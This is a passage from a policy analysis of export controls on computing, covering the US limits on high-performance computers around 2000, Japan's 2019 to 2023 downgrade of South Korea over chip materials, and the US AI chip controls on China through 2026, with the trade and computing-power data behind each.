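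The administration raised the limit to 190,000 after a request from an industry coalition. It justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would sell computers of about that power in early 2002, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000, so American rules, which had been stricter than the allies' during the Cold War, were now looser.

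Rising limits also made promotion to a better tier a weaker reward. In 1999 the United States promoted Brazil, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to tier 1, but by 2002 tier 2 countries no longer needed licenses either, so the promotion had lost its practical value. This made the system a poor tool for getting buyers to accept security standards (aim 3). It did better at keeping foreign buyers on American technology (aim 4), since American companies dominated the growing market.

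### Whether the controls had cost sales

*National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998), a GAO report, found no sign that American companies were losing sales because of foreign availability. American exporters reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries. A German company had made a few sales there. Two of the three main Japanese competitors said they had made none, and the third did not give figures by country. China, India and Russia built few computers of their own, and American officials thought that most of these reached only about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS.

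This evidence from GAO shows that, in 1998, tier 3 buyers had few other places to get an equivalent machine. Because GAO collected it after the 1996 rule had loosened the controls, it doesn't show how many sales stricter controls would have prevented.

The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in global markets. It considered worldwide availability instead, which included American computers already in use abroad. It also argued that slower computers were adequate for many weapons programs. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that American exports of computers and parts helped create foreign availability.

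The Commerce Department relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on open sale, because buyers start replacing it and the manufacturer loses track of the old machines. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS had already reached that point, and that 7,000-MTOPS computers would reach it by 1997.

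The idea is plausible, but GAO found no data or cost estimates to support the figures. The authors said tracking might become difficult after anywhere from 200 to several thousand sales. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 if machines twice as powerful were already uncontrollable. The study also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, although the government had asked it to. Its principal author said the government did not systematically collect the necessary information.

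An Energy Department study concluded in June 1998 that powerful computers would help China's nuclear program most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan's tests that May had given them data that let them make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. But a country building its first, simple nuclear weapon could manage with personal computers.

### Linking small computers into large ones

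In December 2000, GAO concluded that the whole system was ineffective. The controls applied to individual computers, but buyers could link many smaller, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that worked on a problem together. Engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, while the tier 3 limit was 28,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security."

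Suppose a laboratory in a tier 3 country wanted the equivalent of a purpose-built computer just above the 28,000 limit in late 2000.

1. It buys small servers with two of the new 6,100-MTOPS processors each. Each server comes to about 12,200 MTOPS, below both the license limit and the 12,500 level that then required advance notice.
2. A cluster wastes some of its power on coordination. Livermore estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, so assume that this one delivers a third of its combined rating.
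3. The laboratory therefore needs a combined rating of at least 28,000 × 3 = 84,000 MTOPS. Seven servers provide 85,400, which is equivalent to a purpose-built machine of about 28,500.
4. Livermore put the extra cost of linking computers at 10 to 30 percent, so the cluster costs as much as 7.7 to 9.1 separate servers.

If the cluster were half as efficient, the laboratory would need 14 servers, which is still a manageable purchase. The regulations denied the license exception to a seller who knew the buyer would use the parts to exceed the limit, but the buyer could keep quiet about its plans or split the order among several sellers.

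Officials considered controlling the equipment that linked the computers but judged that this would be very difficult, if not impossible. Manufacturers in many countries made the equipment, and it was cheap. The House select committee put the price of a network switch at about $2,000. Some of the software was free on the internet.

Clusters don't help with problems that can't be divided into parts for computers to solve at the same time, and they may be too slow for battlefield systems that need quick answers. Experts at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that commercial software handled on purpose-built machines. Livermore thought this might be less of a problem for India and China, where skilled labor was cheap.

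The Commerce and Defense Departments generally agreed with GAO about clusters and about MTOPS, which left out important factors such as memory speed and the speed of the links between processors. But they refused to convene the expert panel GAO recommended, saying they were already studying the problem. GAO asked for evidence of a comprehensive review and got none. The Commerce Department argued that the best answer to stronger foreign computing was to keep the US military supplied with the latest technology.

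By 2002, government agencies disagreed about clusters. The State Department said that clusters had made powerful computers impossible to control effectively, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful computer. GAO now emphasized the trouble some countries had building good clusters, and warned that higher limits would let them buy better machines instead. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's conclusion in 2000. If clusters were an inferior substitute, the old controls had at least made buyers pay more for worse computing.

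In February 2006 the president replaced MTOPS with a new measure, Weighted TeraFlops, and set a new limit. The law still required the president to report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president had again failed to address all three fully.

### Which weaknesses carry over to AI chips

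Checks on AI chips have almost the same problem. An inspector can count the chips in a data center but can't tell from the count whose programs they are running, and remote access makes this even harder to determine. False end-use statements and resellers in less restricted places are also as useful to AI chip smugglers as they were to the buyers in Changsha.

Like MTOPS, TPP leaves out memory, and any fixed limit becomes outdated as chips improve. In 2000 a Defense Department official suggested controlling computers partly by how fast data moved between processor and memory. The memory limit that BIS applied to chips for China in January 2026 follows the same idea.

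However, officials are under less pressure to keep raising the limit for AI chips than they were for computers. In 2000, the computer industry expected to make tens of thousands of the latest processors and systems each month for ordinary customers. The most powerful AI chips go mainly to data centers, so a limit can stay in place longer before it covers consumer goods. Powerful graphics cards for gamers are a partial exception.

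Clustering is a much smaller loophole for AI chips. The 1996 rule controlled finished computers but let buyers link smaller ones. Today's rules control the chips themselves, so a company linking 10,000 H100s in a restricted country needs permission for all of them. If it instead used uncontrolled chips with a tenth of an H100's TPP, it would need 100,000 to match that total, or 300,000 if the cluster ran at a third of its rated performance. That many chips would be far harder to buy, house and power than seven small servers.

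The links between chips are also harder to replace than in 2000, when a laboratory could use ordinary network equipment. The fastest links are now built into advanced AI chips and servers. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so slow links leave many of them idle. A country that makes many weaker chips and has plenty of electricity could still link them to train large models, but at a higher cost. Weaker chips would be more useful for running trained models, because requests from different users can go to separate groups of chips that barely need to communicate.

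## Japan's downgrading of South Korea, 2019 to 2023

In July 2019 Japan tightened licensing for three materials that South Korean companies use to make chips and screens. In August it removed South Korea, its third-largest trading partner, from the group of countries it trusted most with sensitive exports. Governments rarely demote a friendly country, although the United States did something similar to Singapore in November 2026. The Japanese case is unusually well measured because customs records show how South Korean buyers responded.

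### What the top group allowed

Japan called its most trusted export destinations "white countries" until August 2019, when it renamed them Group A. The list had 27 countries, including South Korea, before the downgrade. CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), a guide from a Japanese nongovernmental export control center, describes two benefits of membership.

One was exemption from catch-all controls, which apply to goods not on the official list of sensitive items. Exporters of such goods need a license only if they know of a weapons risk or the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) tells them to apply.

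The other was the easiest kind of bulk license. A bulk license lets a company export listed goods repeatedly, for up to three years, without asking METI to approve each contract.

| License | Where a company can use it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| General bulk | Group A only | Fairly simple internal checks |
| Special general bulk | Countries in the international export control clubs | Strict internal checks that METI has approved |
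| Special bulk | Established customers | Strict internal checks and a continuing business relationship |
| Individual | Any permitted destination | METI's own review of the contract |

To get an individual license, the exporter sends METI the contract and a certificate in which the buyer promises not to use the goods for military purposes or resell them without consent. METI then checks the buyer.

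Losing Group A status therefore affected South Korea less than the name suggests. Most large Japanese exporters already held one of the stricter bulk licenses and could keep using it. South Korea's own rules were harsher, generally requiring individual licenses to export any listed goods to a country removed from its top group. CISTEC thought this difference explained much of the alarm in Seoul.

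### The two steps of 2019

On July 4, 2019, Japan began requiring individual licenses for sales of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible screens. The requirement covered most chip-grade hydrogen fluoride but only advanced grades of the other two. The main controlled photoresist was the grade for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips.

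Japan's cabinet approved South Korea's removal from Group A on August 2, effective August 28. Japan did not move any more goods to individual licenses, but South Korean companies had reason to fear that it might, as Haggard and Kim explain in *Disrupting Supply Chains*. The catch-all controls covered 4,898 items. For 707 of them, South Korea got more than half of its imports from Japan, and for 82, Japan was its only foreign source.

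### Security measure or retaliation

METI justified the changes by citing "inappropriate incidents" and South Korea's failure to discuss export controls despite Japanese requests. It refused to describe the incidents, saying they concerned individual companies' trade. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019), which is sympathetic to Japan, considers what they might have been. In 2018 Japan shipped about 36,800 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, and South Korean companies sent about 4,000 tons of it to their own factories in China. The South Korean government had approved this, but the Japanese licenses were for use in South Korea. South Korea had also recorded 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015. Seventy involved goods with possible uses in chemical or biological weapons, and a few of those were shipments of hydrogen fluoride, which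 can be used to make the nerve agent sarin.

South Korea called the changes "a clear retaliatory trade measure," according to Embassy News. In 2018 its Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. Japanese officials also mixed this dispute with national security when they explained the changes. According to the Associated Press (2019), Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga cited national security, but also complained that exchanges with South Korea at a recent summit had not produced "satisfactory solutions."

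Both accounts are probably partly right. Sending a controlled chemical to a country that the license doesn't cover is a real breach, even if the buyer owns the factory there. The 156 cases are weaker evidence, because South Korea had caught the exporters itself. None of the incidents CISTEC described involved photoresist or fluorinated polyimide, so they don't explain why Japan chose those materials.

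### The diplomatic cost

In August 2019, South Korea announced that it would end a military intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan that the United States valued highly. It removed Japan from its own top group in September. In November, just before the agreement would have lapsed, it suspended the decision to end it. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, Japanese films and holidays in Japan, and sales at the clothing chain Uniqlo reportedly fell by 40 percent.

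On September 11, South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the individual licenses, but not about its removal from Group A. It argued that Japan had broken the WTO's ban on quantity restrictions and its rule that members treat each other equally. Japan's defenders relied on an exception for essential security interests. JIIA's *Research Group on Economy-Security Linkages #9* (2021) noted that all three materials were on lists agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials.

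The equal-treatment argument could threaten any tiered control, since sorting countries into tiers means treating them differently. CISTEC pointed out that South Korea also sorted countries into tiers and could have faced the same complaint from other countries. The WTO never ruled on the question because South Korea withdrew its case in 2023.

Export control officials from the two countries held formal dialogues in December 2019 and March 2020, but not again until March 2023. That month, South Korea proposed to compensate the wartime laborers through a domestic foundation, and the two countries' leaders held their first summit in four years. On March 23, METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023) made the three materials eligible for the special general bulk license. South Korea restored Japan's status in April. Japan returned South Korea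 to Group A on July 21, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). The timing suggests that the political settlement mattered more than any change in South Korea's export controls.

### How imports from Japan changed

*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) compared South Korean customs data for the 18 months before July 2019 with data for the 18 months starting that month.

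| Material | Change in value of imports from Japan | Japan's share of imports before | Japan's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | −88% | 42.8% | 10.9% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | −17% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Photoresist (shares exclude Belgium) | +10% | 93.6% | 93.8% |

The business cycle could have caused part of any change in exports. To isolate the effect of the controls on hydrogen fluoride, Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's sales to South Korea with its sales to other countries and its sales of related chemicals. They estimated that the controls cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019. An earlier version of the paper estimated a decline of 87.9 percent.

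Kim attributes the decline to buyers who switched suppliers, and writes that Japan never actually restricted exports. This seems wrong for the first few months. According to Haggard and Kim, Japan effectively blocked liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November. Japanese Finance Ministry figures fit their account:

1. In July, exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to 479 tons, 83.7 percent less than in June, as The Japan Times (2019) reported.
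2. In December they reached 794 tons, which was 838 times the November amount, according to Kwon, in *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*. November's exports therefore came to about one ton (794 ÷ 838 ≈ 0.95).
3. The monthly average in 2018 was about 3,070 tons (36,800 ÷ 12), so December's exports were still only about a quarter of the earlier level.

The jump in December seems to reflect the end of a licensing delay. But South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan still fell from 19,835 tons in 2019 to 4,942 tons in 2020, according to customs data cited by ETNews. Companies could get licenses again by then, so imports probably stayed low because Japanese suppliers had lost customers.

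METI licensed the other materials faster. It took about 30 to 40 days for EUV photoresist and about 15 days for fluorinated polyimide, according to CISTEC.

### Where South Korean companies turned

Some of the replacement hydrogen fluoride came from Taiwan and the United States, but much of it seems to have come from South Korea. Kim found that total imports fell by about 53 percent and that imports from China, the other large supplier, also fell. Makioka and Zhang, who used a broader customs category, found no clear change in the total, so the size of the domestic share is uncertain.

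The South Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years to support domestic production of 100 strategic products, including the three materials. In January 2020 it announced that the chemical company Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking. But *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that South Korean companies able to make the controlled materials built more production capacity and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. The subsidies did not measurably raise research either, though companies' profits improved. This suggests that South Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride quickly because they already knew most of what they needed to make it.

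Buyers of photoresist had fewer alternatives, and they stockpiled. Imports from Japan rose by 92 percent in July 2019, fell sharply two months later as companies used up their stocks, and were back to normal after a year. The controlled grade made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight, so these figures are a poor measure of trade in it. Imports from Belgium are a better indicator. Makioka and Zhang estimated that the value of these imports rose more than tenfold, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, which suggests that buyers switched to expensive EUV photoresist.

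The main Belgian supplier was a joint venture of the Japanese chemical company JSR, so South Korean chipmakers still depended on a Japanese company even though they had found another country to buy from. Samsung, South Korea's largest chipmaker, bought at least six months' supply from the joint venture. Japan's own photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, so some of the photoresist that South Korea bought from Belgium may have come from Japan.

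The evidence on fluorinated polyimide is poor because researchers don't agree on which customs category to use. Japan's share of South Korean imports of the material before the controls was 21 percent in Makioka and Zhang's data, 45 percent in Kim's, and over 90 percent in figures that Asia Economy reported.

South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride and photoresists continued to follow different patterns through 2022. Japan's share of hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 32.2 percent in 2019 to 7.7 percent in 2022, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from 88.3 to 77.4 percent, according to Korea International Trade Association figures in Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

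### Whether chip output fell

No study has shown that the controls reduced South Korean chip production. Makioka and Zhang found that the quantity of chips exported fell in late 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak then, and they called the result inconclusive. In October 2019, South Korea's trade ministry said it had no reports of actual harm to production. This is the most persuasive evidence that the controls had not reduced production by then, because the South Korean government had good reason to publicize any damage.

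Makioka and Zhang also estimated that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019, while its equipment exports to China rose about eightfold. They suggest that companies postponed purchases and moved some production to China, where they could get the materials more reliably. If so, controls meant to stop sensitive goods from leaking abroad pushed some chipmaking into China. The trade data can't confirm that production moved, however. A few very expensive machines can swing a quarterly total, and the earlier version of the study put the fall in imports from the Netherlands at only 54.7 percent.

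### Leverage and lost customers

The downgrade did little for aim 3, getting buyers to accept security standards and political alignment. Japan got talks on export controls within months, but South Korea first retaliated, and it made concessions on the wartime labor dispute only after a change of president. The neutral countries that dealt with CoCom in the 1980s had been offered new benefits for better controls, whereas South Korea was publicly losing a benefit it already had, which made concessions look like surrender.

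Results on aim 4, keeping foreign buyers on the exporter's technology, differed by material. Japan lost most of its hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea within months and did not win them back, but it kept most of its photoresist sales.

Kim's explanation is that a downgrade encourages a buyer to stockpile, because a license might be refused, and to switch suppliers, because licensing adds cost and trouble. In Kim's model, buyers mostly stockpile if the exporter supplies over 70 percent of their imports, and mostly switch if it supplies less than half. When Kim let the three materials differ in little except Japan's share, the model predicted that hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan would fall 39 percent in July 2019, but they fell 83 percent. The licensing delay may account for much of the gap.

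Hydrogen fluoride is therefore a poor guide to products with no substitute supplier. A country that loses easy access to the most advanced AI chips can't replace them by expanding factories that already make something similar. Its buyers are in a position closer to Samsung's with EUV photoresist, and would probably hoard, wait for licenses or look for a subsidiary of the same supplier elsewhere. But even a dominant supplier can slowly lose market share. Japan's share of South Korean photoresist imports had fallen to 65.4 percent by 2024, according to SemiMedia (2025).

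Stockpiling would also work better for AI chips than it did for photoresist, because a chip bought before a downgrade can keep running for years, while a factory uses up its photoresist within months.

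## Chip controls on China since 2022 and what they have achieved

Chinese AI companies had this kind of chance to stockpile between October 2022 and October 2023. The United States had barred Nvidia from selling them its best chips, but Nvidia designed versions that stayed within the limits and sold them in China for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used 2,048 of these chips to train V3, the model behind its sudden fame in January 2025.

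The controls on China are the most direct test of aim 1, keeping chips and computing power from restricted states. They changed direction in January 2026, when US officials became willing to consider selling China a chip with the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, which they had refused to sell to China since 2022.

### How the restricted group came to be defined

BIS issued the first of these controls on October 7, 2022. They covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip until that year, only just met both thresholds. The rule applied to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology. The rule also restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment,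 which may have mattered at least as much as the limits on chips.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Refused from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Refused from October 2022 |
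| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed without a license until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The H800 kept all of the H100's computing power, more than three times the A100's. DeepSeek's engineers used software that let the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, which recovered much of the efficiency lost to the H800's slower links between chips.

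In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 alone triggered the control. It also began to measure performance density, or a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. This stops a manufacturer from splitting one powerful processor into several small ones that each stay below the TPP limit. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed a license. Its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it better at running trained models than expected from its TPP.

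The 2023 rule also turned a control on one country into a tiered system. The original rule had applied to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. The 2023 rule extended the strict treatment to every country in D:5, the arms embargo group. Roughly 20 countries in D:1 or D:4 but not D:5, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, became a middle group. Sellers also needed a license to export to these countries, but officials reviewed the applications under a more lenient policy.

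The arms embargo list has little to do with AI and includes countries such as Haiti and Somalia. The State Department lifted its embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, and BIS removed the country from D:5 in February 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Cambodia stayed in D:1, so it moved from the restricted group to the middle one as a side effect of an arms decision.

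In 2023, BIS applied its chip controls to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China, even when the chips are going elsewhere. Without this headquarters rule, a Chinese company could avoid the country-based controls by building a data center in Germany. The rule depends on who owns the buyer, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips from a German one. It remained in force after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework in 2025, and Miller & Chevalier note that BIS had to remind exporters of this in May 2026.

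### The H200 rule of January 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15 for the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and weaker chips. To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet these main conditions:

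1. The total computing power of the product exported to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s at home, it can export up to 500,000.
2. The exports can't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American buyers.
3. The chips can't go to military, intelligence or weapons users, either directly or by remote access.
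4. The buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of any remote users with ties to China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
5. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says.

The last condition means that chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China. A day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for most domestic uses. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) links the tariff to Trump's earlier promise that the government would receive 25 percent of the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government routes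 the chips through the United States and taxes them as imports.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' operations outside China. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Frankfurt, where American officials could have inspected it far more easily. That is hard to reconcile with a policy meant to prevent misuse of the chips.

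The official justification was closer to aim 4, keeping foreign buyers on American technology. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Many members of Congress were skeptical. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced a bill that would require 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS could license such a sale.

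### What the United States licensed and what arrived

Mast's committee released the licensing figures in November 2026. The table combines them with Reuters' reporting on what happened to the chips, which AsiaOne published in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| Stage | Number of chips |
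|---|---|
| Exporters applied to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| US officials approved | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Delivered to several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each |

The Chinese government was the main obstacle. In January, Chinese customs temporarily stopped clearing H200s, and officials reportedly told companies not to buy them unless necessary. No chips had arrived by May, and in July Kessler told Congress there had been "very few" shipments. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August, but Chinese companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong may have suited both governments as a location, because American export rules treat it as part of China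 while Chinese customs treats it as separate from the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, those sales come to about 80,000 chips, while the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Either most of the Hong Kong chips do not appear in the quarter's sales, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, is too high.

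The approvals included 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total, for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question" whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications. McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China," but most of the 272,000 had probably not been delivered. The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's lists and does not itself prohibit a sale, so the approvals don't show that officials broke the rule, though they do show that its exclusion of military users was narrower than it sounds.

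### China's share of the world's computing power

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, its running collection of findings, that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power. Including them would raise the share to 7 or 8 percent.

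China's share would probably have been low even without controls, because its AI companies have less money. Epoch estimates that the AI revenue of the six leading Chinese companies is about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies would buy far more if they could. Some exporters may have inflated their applications because they expected officials to approve fewer chips than they requested.

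If the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of China's total, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the measure is based on TPP, so the 879,000 approved H200s alone would have increased China's stock by over 40 percent.

### What limits Huawei

Chinese buyers who can't get American chips turn mainly to Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips Huawei and Nvidia would each produce in 2026 by each chip's computing power.

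| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent using the extremes of Epoch's ranges. In six months, US officials approved almost exactly as many chips for China as Huawei's total. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, China would have gained as much computing power as it gets from a full year of Huawei's production.

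Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. Epoch estimates that Chinese-made supplies would cover only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 would use a slower type that is easier to make in China. The stockpile should run out during 2026, and if Huawei then relied entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

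The other problem is manufacturing. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so SMIC, its leading chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei's best chip for 2026 has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips and connecting more of them. One of its systems already links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. Even so, Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

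Comparisons in H100-equivalents leave out software, where Nvidia is well ahead, so Huawei's real position is probably worse than they suggest. The gap is narrower once price is considered. If Huawei's best chip costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, a dollar buys about as much memory speed from Huawei as from Nvidia, which matters for running trained models. Epoch's forecasts also assume that smuggling does not grow enormously, but even smuggled memory equal to ten times China's entire domestic supply would bring Huawei to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

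Huawei is held back largely by the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, which are separate from the controls on finished chips. The United States could therefore sell China more finished chips while still holding back its chip industry, or restrict finished chips while easing the controls on equipment and memory. Arguments about "the chip controls" often treat the two sets of controls as one policy.

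### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the strongest American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023.

The gap looks even smaller in test scores. *US vs China* quotes Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The 2.7 points seem to come from a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer, while the older figures probably come from exams in subjects such as mathematics and programming. If so, the two can't be compared directly. A model with a small lead in votes can also be much better at long, difficult tasks.

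A lag of months between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that the controls failed. Chinese developers can learn from published research and train their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), issued after a classified briefing that April, said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage but that China was catching up through smuggling, distillation and remote access. The underlying intelligence is secret, and the two Republican chairmen were already committed to tighter controls. But if distillation accounts for much of China's progress, Chinese models would stay close behind even if the chip controls worked perfectly, unless American companies could prevent distillation.

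Developers need computing power to run experiments and serve customers, as well as to train their best models. As models increasingly work as agents, a country with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many agents. A seven-month lag between the best American and Chinese models may therefore understate the American advantage.

### Whether denial slows China or speeds it up

The case for the controls is that they keep AI chips scarce in China. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should remain because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. Chinese developers have felt the shortage. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, training of DeepSeek's next model fell behind schedule because it used Huawei chips, and the company still generated most of its output for users on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West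 on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Critics reply that more efficient methods make up for scarce chips. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie argued that better software was eroding the advantage that hardware controls were supposed to protect, so each new limit would achieve less. Their main example was Tencent, which ran its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, the chips Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits.

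DeepSeek's V3 seemed to support them a month later. The company reported that the training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million in rental costs, excluding earlier research and experiments. But DeepSeek used H800s, which it could buy legally only because the 2022 rule had left a gap, so the result is at least as good an argument for writing the first rule well. American developers can also use the efficient methods DeepSeek published, and run them on many more chips.

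In April 2025 the United States began to require a license for the H20, which closed the gap that *Whack-a-Chip* had described, and Nvidia's official sales to China paused. The government then changed course, and by May 2026 it had licensed Tencent to buy 150,000 chips of the H200's class, each with almost seven times the H20's TPP. The paper's title implies that Washington would keep restricting each new chip, but in 2026 it stopped doing so for this class. The paper's point about efficiency still holds for any particular level of ability, which takes less computing power to reach every year. It is less persuasive about the frontier, where developers with more chips keep moving ahead.

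The self-sufficiency argument is that, over the longer term, Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, giving Huawei more money and more engineers working on its software. During 2025, after the H20 restrictions halted Nvidia's sales, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

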